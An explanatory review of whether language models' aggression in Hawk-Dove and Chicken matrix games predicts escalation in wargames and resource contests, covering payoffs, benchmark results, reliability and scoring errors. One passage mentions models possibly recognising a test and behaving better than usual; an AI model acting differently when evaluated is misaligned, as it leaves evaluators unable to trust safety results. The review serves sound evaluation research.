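# Does aggression in simple matrix games predict escalation by AI agents in wargames and resource contests?

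## What is a Hawk rate, and what would it mean for it to predict escalation?

The Hawk-Dove game is a model of conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players want the same prize. Each either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way if the other fights (Dove), and both do worst if both fight. Political scientists usually call the same game Chicken, after two drivers who speed toward each other to see who will swerve. More recently, researchers have started giving the game to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe the game in a prompt and ask the model to choose, many times over. A model's Hawk rate is the share of its choices that are aggressive.

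The Hawk rate is appealing mostly because it is easy to measure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI might support human judgment in a crisis. He ran 21 simulated nuclear crises, which produced roughly 780,000 words of model reasoning, while a Hawk-Dove choice takes one word. If the Hawk rate predicted how models behave in simulations like Payne's, anyone could screen a new model quickly. But a Hawk rate means little without the payoffs of the game used to measure it.

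### The payoffs and the equilibrium

The game comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them on their own species. Male snakes, for instance, wrestle each other without biting. They used a computer to simulate contests between five strategies. Each contest ran over many moves, and at each move an animal could use a safe tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. The strategy they named Hawk always used the dangerous tactic. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 per contest, while an animal that fled at the first sign of danger averaged +19.5.

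The version with only two actions arrived three years later, when Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, boiled the contest down to a table. Games of this sort, where a table of payoffs for each pair of choices is the whole description, go by the name of matrix games. Let V be the value of the prize and C the cost of losing a fight. (Maynard Smith and Parker wrote D for the cost; C is the usual letter now, as in *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026).) The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

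| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize, V, or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves settle peacefully, and each gets V/2 on average.

Now suppose a player faces opponents who play Hawk with probability p. The expected payoffs are:

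- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (V − Cp)/2, which *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) also gives. Hawk therefore has the higher payoff when p is below V/C, and Dove does when p is above it. At p = V/C the payoffs are equal, so no player gains by changing its choice alone. This makes V/C the Nash equilibrium, which is defined by that condition, for players who can't tell themselves apart. All of this assumes that C is larger than V.

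If V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks get −3 each, a Hawk gets 4 from a Dove, the Dove gets 0, and two Doves get 2 each. The equilibrium Hawk share is 4/10, or 40%, because the two strategies earn the same against opponents who play Hawk 40% of the time. Hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and Dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

### Why a rate means nothing without its payoffs

Suppose a model plays Hawk 40% of the time. That is the equilibrium rate when V = 4 and C = 10. If C, the penalty for losing a fight, rises to 40, the equilibrium rate falls to 10%, so the same model now plays Hawk four times as often as the payoffs justify. If C is 5 instead, the equilibrium rate is 80%, and playing Hawk 40% of the time looks timid by comparison.

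Published payoffs do differ this much. The Chicken game in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) pays 0 to each driver if both swerve and −10 to each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. When the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight earns 1 − 11p on average and swerving earns −p, so the equilibrium rate is 10%. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and recorded what amounts to a Hawk rate, the fraction of Chicken rounds in which a model took the risky option. His list of games describes Chicken without numbers, so a reader can't work out from the list what rate to expect from a sensible player.

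In theory only the ratio of V to C matters, so a prize of 0.4 and a cost of 1 also give 40%. Language models' choices seem to depend on the size of the payoffs as well. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents incurred higher penalties across models and languages when the payoffs of a cooperation game were cut to a tenth, which suggests that they defected more often. At least one of these results looks like a mistake that a count of aggressive choices would have recorded as aggression. Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with the reduced payoffs, apparently misread the units and maximised its penalties instead of minimising them.

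The Hawk rate with the highest expected payoff also depends on the opponent. At V = 4 and C = 10, it is 100% against an opponent who plays Hawk 30% of the time, but 0% against one who plays Hawk 50% of the time. A model's Hawk rate of 100% may therefore reflect a preference for fighting, or just an expectation that opponents will back down.

Different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average Hawk rate. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) points out that a population can reach the share V/C in many ways, with every animal mixing its actions or with some animals always fighting and others never. Similarly, a model's 40% rate could come from something like a weighted coin toss on every trial, or from always fighting under four wordings of the prompt and never under the other six. Maynard Smith and Parker found that if the players can see some difference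 between them, such as who got to the prize first, then "fight if you came first, retreat if you came second" is a stable strategy. A model that followed it and held each role half the time would have a Hawk rate of 50% but would never get into a fight against a copy of itself.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma is a different game

Much of the evidence people cite for language models being aggressive or peaceful comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

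Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hawk-Dove has no move that is best against every opponent. The best reply to a fighter is to yield, which scores 0, while fighting back scores −3. The aggressive choice therefore means something different in each game. A model that expects the worst of its opponent protects itself by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same expectation should make it yield in Hawk-Dove. A model can also defect without any hostility, simply by applying the textbook argument for defecting. Affonso describes GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 1.5% of the time, as reasoning this way.

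Whether a conflict is a Hawk-Dove game or a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how bad losing a fight is. If the prize stays at 4 but the harm from losing a fight falls from 10 to 2, the payoffs become 1 each for two Hawks, 4 and 0 for a Hawk against a Dove, and 2 each for two Doves. Hawk now gets a higher payoff than Dove against either opponent, yet two Doves still do better than two Hawks, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Maynard Smith and Parker's rule for this case, where the prize outweighs the injury, is to always escalate.

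The early literature moved freely between Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* mentions Hawk-Dove and the Cuban missile crisis as background, then tests GPT-3.5 on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso's main result, a 48-fold spread in cooperation between models, also comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, while most models scored close together on his risk-taking measure.

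Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the games apart more carefully in *GT-HarmBench*. Their benchmark has 1,535 short stories about AI risks, of which 490 have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma and 379 that of Chicken. One of the Prisoner's Dilemmas casts the model as a defence minister who must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. But a real danger can often be described by more than one game, and an arms race could be modelled as either of these two. When they had GPT-5.1 judge which of six games could describe each risk involving several actors, each risk fitted three games on average.

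Their scores also need careful interpretation because they count choices that maximise the two players' total payoff, and in Chicken this is often not the same as counting peaceful choices. In the table above, two Doves get V in total, and so do a Hawk and a Dove, so playing Hawk against a Dove doesn't reduce the pair's total payoff.

### Crisis simulations and resource contests

A crisis simulation, or wargame, is a role-play over several turns in which models act for rival states and choose from a list of diplomatic and military actions. The list is often an escalation ladder, an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, with actions ranked as rungs from concession to all-out war. Payne's game has a ladder of 30 options, from total surrender to thermonuclear launch, and the models see only verbal descriptions, without numbers that would reveal the order. Each turn, a model assesses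 the situation, forecasts the rival's next move, announces an intention and picks an action, which may differ from the announced one. Both sides choose at the same time. Occasionally a random accident replaces a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows it was an accident. A game like this has no single natural score. You could use the highest rung a model reached, its average rung, or whether it ever used a nuclear weapon, and a model could look reckless on one measure and moderate on another.

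In a resource contest, agents gather, share, deplete or take resources over many steps. Affonso's set of games includes a much simpler related game, in which two players harvest from a stock of 100 units. Each can take up to 50, but if they take more than 70 between them, the stock collapses and both get nothing. Affonso classes it as a cooperation game, but it resembles Chicken in that the best reply to a rival who takes 50 is to take only 20. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50 simulated worlds built at DeepMind, including Commons Harvest, Territory and two that embed Chicken. The agents in its benchmark runs learned by trial and error over a billion steps each. They weren't language models, so GPT or Claude may not behave the same way, but the same kinds of wrongdoing are possible for any agent. It can strip a shared stock bare without attacking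 its neighbours, or rob them while the stock stays healthy, and "aggression" could refer to either.

### Predicting level, order or direction

Saying that a Hawk rate "predicts" escalation could mean at least three things.

Predicting escalation could mean predicting how much a model escalates. This would require a conversion from Hawk rates to levels of escalation, so that a 40% rate corresponds to, say, conventional strikes but no nuclear use. Whether a 40% rate is ordinary or reckless play depends on the game's cost of fighting, so no conversion could hold across studies unless it took the payoffs into account.

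A weaker claim is that Hawk rates predict the order of the models, so that the model with the highest Hawk rate escalates the most, the one with the second highest escalates the second most, and so on. We don't need to decide what the right Hawk rate is to test this, as long as every model plays the same game against the same opponents. Knowing the order would be enough for a buyer choosing between models. But the Hawk rates have to really differ, because if every model hardly ever plays Hawk, their order is mostly noise.

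A Hawk rate predicts direction if a change that makes a model play Hawk more often, such as a new instruction or a new version, also makes it escalate more in a simulation. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. If defection counts as aggression, a directional prediction would be that GPT-5 Nano also escalates further in a simulation. A developer testing a safety fix cares more about direction than about how models rank. The Hawk rate can predict direction even when it doesn't predict rank. For example, a threatening prompt might make every model more aggressive in both settings, even though the most aggressive model in the simulation is a mild one in the matrix game.

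All three are questions of external validity, the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. Whether a simulated crisis resembles a real one is a further, harder question of external validity. Reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated, comes before any of these. Cobben and colleagues reran part of their benchmark five times, and the Chicken scores of the 13 models still available had standard deviations of only 0.01 to 0.05. Affonso's nine frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, which he lists as a limitation. An unreliable measure tends to push a correlation toward zero even where a real link exists, though statisticians have a correction for this.

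The usual way to compare how two tests order the same models is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two orderings agree. The common version is Spearman's rho. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the matrix game and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in the simulation. The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

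When there are few models, their rankings on two measures can easily match by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely. Three models can be ranked in only six, so a perfect match occurs by chance one time in six. This matters for the closest thing to a direct claim in the literature so far. Payne reports "striking parallels" between the personalities of his three models and those of earlier models from the same companies in Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. But the comparison covers only three companies, involves different generations of models, and uses a game in which backing down is never the best reply.

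## How often do language models play Hawk?

Three studies from 2026 each tested ten or more language models in Chicken, and they give different impressions of how often models play Hawk. Most of the 25 models Affonso tested hardly ever did. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten downloadable models that seem to have played Hawk in a little over a third of rounds, including one that did so almost every time. GT-HarmBench tested 15 models, but its scores don't translate directly into Hawk rates. Each study used its own payoffs, wording and opponents, so differences between their results may not reflect differences between the models.

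### Affonso's repeated games

Affonso has the largest sample. In each prompt, he described the payoffs in words, listed the moves and payoffs of every earlier round, and asked the model to choose between two options labelled with arbitrary letters such as J and F. He also told the models how many rounds the game would last, which was ten for Chicken. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of scripted opponents, with five games per pairing. Nine frontier models played only the scripted opponents, once each.

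Affonso's risk category contains Chicken, a version of Chicken with a larger penalty for crashing, and two communication games in which one player sends a message and the other acts on it. On his risk-taking index, 20 of the 25 models score below 0.09. He thinks the low scores fit with training that penalises extreme outputs, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

Judging by the index, most models probably swerve more than about nine times out of ten, but it isn't entirely clear which games the index covers. The supplement defines the risk-taking rate for Chicken games only, while the main text uses the index to describe the whole category. If the index averages in zeros from the two communication games, the true risk-taking rate in Chicken could be nearly twice as high.

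Affonso gives no separate rates for ordinary and high-stakes Chicken. Comparing them would show whether models respond to how bad a crash is. A model that plays Hawk 15% of the time in the ordinary version and 1% in the high-stakes one is probably responding to the payoffs, but one that plays it 8% of the time in both isn't. He has published the full dataset, so anyone could calculate the separate rates.

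A model that plays Hawk 9% of the time also isn't necessarily timid. The equilibrium rate is 10% with the Chicken payoffs discussed earlier, so if Affonso's payoffs are similar, a model with an index of 0.09 is playing Hawk at close to the equilibrium rate.

### From a GT-HarmBench score to a Hawk rate

Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write the benchmark's stories from a catalogue of AI risks, with a payoff between −10 and 10 for each player in each outcome. GPT-5.1 then graded the scenarios for realism and game structure, and the researchers kept only those that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. When two people independently sorted 30 of the stories by game, they agreed on 26.

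The average score on the 379 Chicken scenarios is 0.77. Claude 4.5 Opus scores highest, at 0.92, and Qwen3 8B lowest, at 0.36. Nine of the 15 models score between 0.87 and 0.92. GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 0.88, and OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 score 0.89 and 0.91, so there's little sign of a trend across those generations.

Subtracting these scores from 1 does not give a Hawk rate. The main results come from self-play, where a model plays a copy of itself, and the score counts total payoff, so a Hawk and a Dove can sometimes score the same as two Doves.

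We can estimate how often such ties occur from a comparison Cobben and colleagues made between their score and two others that reward only mutual restraint in Chicken. The best outcome was the same under all three scores in 90% of the 1,535 scenarios, and all the exceptions were in Chicken. There were roughly 150 exceptions, or about 40% of the Chicken scenarios.

This is enough to put limits on each model's Hawk rate. Claude 4.5 Opus failed in 8% of scenarios. At the low end, every failure was a case of one copy fighting and the other yielding, which gives a Hawk rate of 4%. At the high end, every failure was a crash, and one copy also fought in each of the tied scenarios without losing any marks. That adds half of 40% to the 8%, for a Hawk rate of 28%. The same arithmetic for other models gives:

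| Model | Chicken score | Possible Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.92 | 4–28% |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 6–32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 7–33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 | 11–41% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.66 | 17–54% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 23–66% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.36 | 34–82% |

Qwen3 8B seems to play Hawk more often than Claude 4.5 Opus, since their ranges of possible Hawk rates don't overlap. For most other pairs in the table, the score doesn't show which model has the higher Hawk rate. GPT-5 Nano could easily be less aggressive than GPT-4o if GPT-5 Nano's failures were mostly one-sided and GPT-4o played Hawk as often as the ties allowed.

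An answer the software can't read also counts as a failure, so a model that produced gibberish would look like a model that crashes. This probably isn't a big factor here. The benchmark includes 28 easy scenarios with no conflict of interest, and a model that often gave unreadable answers should have failed some of those too. Every model scored at least 0.96 on them, and Qwen3 8B got them all right.

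The other worry with invented emergencies is that models may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test, and it found such signs in 0.34% of samples on average. This check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

### Ten small models, one round at a time

Mammadli and colleagues give the most direct measurements. They took ten models from four families (Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen), with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and had every pair play 300 separate rounds of Chicken. Each model made about 2,700 choices across its nine opponents, with no history of earlier rounds.

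The most striking result comes from IBM's Granite family. Granite4.1 8B dared (went straight) in 96% of rounds, while the smaller 3B and larger 30B versions never did. Neither the developer nor the size of the model explains this difference in any simple way. It would also be a mistake to assume that other models in a family behave like the one tested.

Mammadli and colleagues show the other seven models' dare rates only in charts, but the payoffs indicate roughly how aggressive the group was. They rescaled each game's payoffs to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. In Chicken, a model that dares earns 100 if its opponent swerves and 0 if they crash, so the average payoff of a model that nearly always dares is roughly the percentage of rounds in which its opponents swerved. Granite4.1 8B, which nearly always dared, averaged 69.6. Allowing for the few rounds in which it swerved,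 its nine opponents must have dared about 30% of the time. Two of them were the Granite models that never dared, so the other seven must have averaged nearly 40%.

This level of aggression lowered the models' own payoffs. The two Granite models that always swerved had the highest average payoffs of the ten, 87.5 and 87.3. Dove beats Hawk only when opponents fight more often than the equilibrium rate, so these opponents were fighting too often. Mammadli and colleagues treat payoffs as a sign of strategic competence, but in this group a high payoff in Chicken mostly reflects restraint. Granite4.1 8B would have come first against opponents that always swerve.

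All three studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which allows a rough comparison. Its payoff in Mammadli and colleagues' version was 69.9, nearly the same as Granite4.1 8B's, and it could hardly have reached that without daring in most rounds. Yet its GT-HarmBench score of 0.87 implies a Hawk rate of no more than about 33%. The model seems to play Hawk habitually in a bare one-round game but mostly Dove when the game is presented as a story about a serious risk. The payoffs also differ, so the story may not be the cause. Either way, Llama has no single Hawk rate that could be used to predict its behavior elsewhere.

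### How many repetitions are enough?

Mammadli and colleagues also asked how many times a game must be repeated to measure differences between models reliably. They note that for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, about five runs make the estimates much more stable. Games are noisier because the result depends on what the opponent does. In Chicken, the gap between the best and worst models was 22% of the average payoff, while a single model's payoff typically varied by 36% of its own average from one run to the next.

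They worked out the smallest difference between two models, A and B, that a test of a given size could detect:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

K is the number of repetitions against each opponent, and M is the number of opponents the two models share (eight). The σ terms measure how much each model's payoff varies between runs against the same opponent, and ω measures how much the gap between the two models varies across opponents. The 2.8 comes from the usual conventions of a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

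The share of model pairs that could be told apart stopped growing at around 150 repetitions because the σ terms in the formula shrink toward zero as K grows, while ω doesn't change. With eight opponents, the detectable difference can never fall much below ω, however many times the game is repeated. So 150 repetitions don't guarantee that the models are ranked correctly, but more repetitions hardly help beyond that point, and a tester should add opponents instead.

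These figures are for payoffs. A Hawk rate is less noisy because, at least in a one-round game, it depends only on the model's own choice. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 150 choices and about 22 points with 20. A handful of runs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 0% from one of 96%.

Mammadli and colleagues used the default set-up of an existing game platform, so the 2,700 choices measure very precisely how Granite4.1 8B responds to that set-up. Repeating the same game can't show whether the model would still dare if someone rewrote the instructions.

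### Too many models near zero

Hawk rates can't reliably rank models if most of them hardly ever play Hawk, a problem test designers call a floor effect.

By Affonso's description, each of the nine frontier models in his study played Chicken against seven scripted opponents and made about 70 choices. If one model's true Hawk rate is 5% and another's is 2%, the first should play Hawk three or four times in 70 rounds and the second once or twice. Treating the rounds as independent, there is nearly a one in four chance that the second model plays Hawk at least as often as the first, which would hide or reverse the true order. Independence is a generous assumption, because moves within a ten-round game influence each other.

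Noise in a ranking can greatly weaken a correlation. Suppose five of Affonso's 25 models have clearly higher Hawk rates than the rest, and the order of the other 20 is random. Even if those five are also the most escalatory models in a crisis simulation, in exactly the same order, the expected rank correlation across all 25 models is only about 0.49. A researcher might report this as a moderate relationship between the two tests, although the Hawk rate ranks five models perfectly and gives no information about the order of the other 20.

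GT-HarmBench has the same difficulty at the other end of its scale. The nine models that score between 0.87 and 0.92 have standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03 between repeated runs, so neighbouring models could easily swap ranks. They include most of the better-known commercial models, the ones a defence ministry is most likely to want to compare.

Language models don't inevitably play Hawk at rates near zero, since Mammadli and colleagues' models often dared. A tester could also try to raise the rates by lowering the cost of a fight. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 8, the equilibrium rate is 50%, which leaves room for models to play Hawk more or less often than that. This works only if models respond to the payoffs, and a model that swerves regardless of them will stay at zero.

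### Empty answers recorded as moves

Some of the differences between models may come from mistakes in the benchmarks rather than from the models' choices. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked the raw transcripts of their own earlier benchmark, which covered 1,855 interactions between seven models, and found serious mistakes. The benchmark didn't include Chicken, but the mistakes weren't specific to the games it used.

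The worst problem was that Pechon-Elkins and Chun had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models reached the cap before deciding on a move and returned an empty answer. The software that read the answers then filled in a fixed move without raising an error. In one game, where two players try to converge on the same word, the software had filled in 35.7% of the recorded moves this way. The published profile of one model, Kimi K2, turned out to be invalid.

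Filling in unreadable answers with a default move can distort a model's Hawk rate. Say a model gives a readable answer 60% of the time and plays Hawk in half of those cases. Its recorded Hawk rate will be 30% if the software records unreadable answers as Dove, and 70% if it records them as Hawk. The best estimate of the true rate, based on the readable answers, is 50%.

An error like this one is worse than ordinary noise because it could create a false correlation between two tests. Models that reason at length are the most likely to run out of space before they answer. If a researcher used the same software for a matrix game and a crisis simulation, and it recorded missing answers as the peaceful option in both, these models would look peaceful in both. The Hawk rate would then appear to predict escalation, but only because both measures reflected how long the models' reasoning was.

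Affonso sensibly allowed 4,096 tokens for standard models and 16,384 for models that reason before answering, and excluded answers that the software couldn't read. He reports that these made up under 1% of answers for every model and game.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had also been comparing their models with the wrong standard. In their bluffing game, each player privately draws a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Their original paper gave an equilibrium bluff rate of 0.34, derived from payoffs that didn't match the game the models played. The correct rate for that game is two thirds when the number drawn is 3 or lower. A model that bluffed on half of its low numbers would have looked reckless compared with 0.34 but cautious compared with two thirds. Chicken is much simpler to solve, but the same mistake can happen whenever a paper's stated payoffs differ from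 the ones in the prompt.

Some findings that survived the audit suggest that a Hawk rate could be useful. The models' bluff rates ranged from 11% to 73%, and a model's own bluff rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. Simple rates like this seem to capture a real tendency in a model, at least within one game.

But the corrected data also show that framing can change which model bluffs more. Under the original wording, Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 8%. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun presented the same game in a different frame, Claude Haiku's rate stayed about the same, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to between 65% and 67%.

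## Is a model that is aggressive in one matrix game aggressive in another?

If language models have a general tendency toward aggression, it should carry over more readily from one matrix game to another than to any other setting. Two matrix games can share the same wording, software, opponents and one-word answers, and differ only in their payoffs. A wargame differs from a matrix game in nearly all of these. A tendency that doesn't carry over between matrix games is therefore unlikely to carry over to a wargame. If how often a model plays Hawk still predicted escalation, there would have to be another explanation; for example, that particular crisis might have the payoffs of Chicken.

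So far, models have shown only a weak tendency to behave the same way from one game to another, and this tendency seems to depend heavily on how the games are presented.

### Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken in one benchmark

GT-HarmBench allows the cleanest comparison because the same 15 models played both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in similar stories with the same scoring. Its Prisoner's Dilemma score is easier to interpret than its Chicken score. Cobben and colleagues checked that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, so the score is the share of those stories in which both copies of a model cooperated.

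The table ranks the models on each game, with 1 as the most cooperative. Tied models share an average rank, and d² is the squared difference in rank.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma (rank) | Chicken (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 (1) | 0.92 (1) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 (2) | 0.87 (8.5) | 42.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 (3) | 0.88 (7) | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 (4) | 0.71 (11) | 49 |
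| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (5) | 0.90 (4) | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.66 (6) | 0.89 (5.5) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 (7) | 0.91 (2.5) | 20.25 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.49 (8) | 0.66 (12) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.44 (9) | 0.89 (5.5) | 12.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 (10) | 0.36 (15) | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 (11) | 0.91 (2.5) | 72.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.13 (12) | 0.44 (14) | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 (13) | 0.79 (10) | 9 |
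| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 (14) | 0.87 (8.5) | 30.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 (15) | 0.54 (13) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 301.5, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 301.5)/(15 × 224), or 0.46. A version of the formula that allows for ties gives the same figure. This fits Cobben and colleagues' cautious description of "some tendency" for models that defect in one game to defect in the other. But with only 15 models, a correlation this far from zero would turn up by chance about 8% of the time, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.8. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats models from the same company as independent.

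Most of the agreement between the two rankings comes from the difference between high and low scorers in Chicken. The nine models that score 0.87 or more in Chicken average 0.59 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other six average about 0.30. Within each group the two rankings hardly agree, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09. Splitting the models by their Chicken scores inevitably weakens the correlations somewhat, but the nine models' Prisoner's Dilemma scores run from 0.08 to 0.98 even though their Chicken scores are almost identical.

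Gemini 3 Flash is the biggest outlier, scoring 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.91 in Chicken. DeepSeek V3.2 is similar, scoring 0.08 and 0.87. Random variation can't explain gaps this wide, since the standard deviations of these scores between repeated runs were only 0.01 or 0.02. Without these two models, the correlation rises to 0.60.

Both models may just be following a cautious rule. A model that always expects the worst of its opponent would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and yield in Chicken, so the same rule would make it look extremely aggressive in the first game and equally peaceful in the second.

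Cobben and colleagues similarly suggest that the disastrous payoffs in Chicken deter models that often defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also used a model to classify the written reasoning of four models, including DeepSeek V3.2, across all six games in the benchmark. Reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common in decisions that led to a worse collective outcome. This pattern looks more like self-interest than hostility, though the analysis can't show that the stated reasoning caused the choices.

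Grok 4.1 Fast is a better candidate for a generally aggressive model, as it scores 0.02 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.54 in Chicken. Claude 4.5 Opus comes first in both games. A trait that separates only the extremes could still help identify an unusually aggressive model, but not rank the models in between.

### The same kind of game, presented differently

Changing how a game is presented can alter the models' ranking as much as changing the game itself. Affonso also measured cooperation in seven of the GT-HarmBench models, but he used ten-round games with neutral labels and no story. He labels the results as Prisoner's Dilemma rates in his opening figure, but according to his supplementary table they are averages over ten cooperation games. Only four of these are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the others include public goods games and a game with a shared stock.

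| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's games | Prisoner's Dilemma score in GT-HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.49 |

The rank correlation between models' cooperation in Affonso's games and in the GT-HarmBench stories is 0.36, but it falls to −0.5 without the two Claude models. Both Gemini models cooperate far more than Llama, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games, but far less than all three in the stories. With five models, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but the changes in individual models' behavior are too large to dismiss.

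Repetition probably explains much of the change in the Gemini models. In a ten-round game, a player has a selfish reason to cooperate early because the opponent may cooperate in return. That reason is absent in the last round and in a one-round game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and 54.1% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Affonso puts Gemini 3 Flash in the same category. Claude Opus 4.5 still cooperated in 56.3% of final rounds. In GT-HarmBench's one-round stories, which resemble a final round, the Gemini models mostly defect, while Claude Opus 4.5 cooperates almost every time.

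Repetition can't explain GPT-5 Nano's results, because removing future rounds should make cooperation less likely, and the model cooperated only 2.4% of the time even in Affonso's first round. The most likely explanation is that Cobben and colleagues presented the games as stories. When they removed the stories and gave models only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models reached mutual defection about 91% of the time on average. Keeping the stories but adding the payoffs lowered the collective-outcome scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. Scores for the GPT-5 family fell by 15 to 30 points, among the largest drops, while those for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

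The opponents also differ, which affects some models' cooperation rates more than others'. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3% after its opponent had defected, so its average of 56.8% depends heavily on which opponents it met. GPT-5 Nano would have looked uncooperative against any opponents, since it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection.

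The scoring could also explain part of the difference. GT-HarmBench counts a Prisoner's Dilemma as a success only if both copies cooperate. If exactly one copy of Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in every failed story, its individual cooperation rate would be 59%, slightly higher than in Affonso's games, but that is unlikely. The scoring makes no real difference to the conclusion for GPT-5 Nano. Its individual rate in the stories must be at least 49%. In Affonso's versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can't be much above 4%, or its average across the ten games would be higher than 1.5%.

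The reversal probably happened because repetition made the Gemini models more cooperative and stories made GPT-5 Nano more cooperative. Running the GT-HarmBench stories for ten rounds could test this explanation. If it is right, the Gemini models should cooperate much more until the last round.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* compares English and Vietnamese versions of repeated cooperation games and reports that the language sometimes affected the models' apparent strategies as much as the choice of model did. It tested older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large), but a Hawk rate measured only in English would miss any such effect.

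### Cooperation, bargaining and trust

Affonso argues that cooperation and aggressive bargaining are separate traits. One of his bargaining games is the Nash demand game, in which two players simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. The game resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a large demand is a small one. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, apparently regardless of how cooperative they were in other games.

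The data don't quite support this claim, which would be strong evidence against a general aggression trait. Affonso's example is a model that cooperates 70% of the time and doesn't demand less in bargaining. Only his frontier Claude models cooperated that often, and they played only scripted opponents. He also reports that the Claude models demanded 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game while OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some relationship between cooperation and bargaining demands. And if every model demands roughly half or less, bargaining demands can't distinguish the models well.

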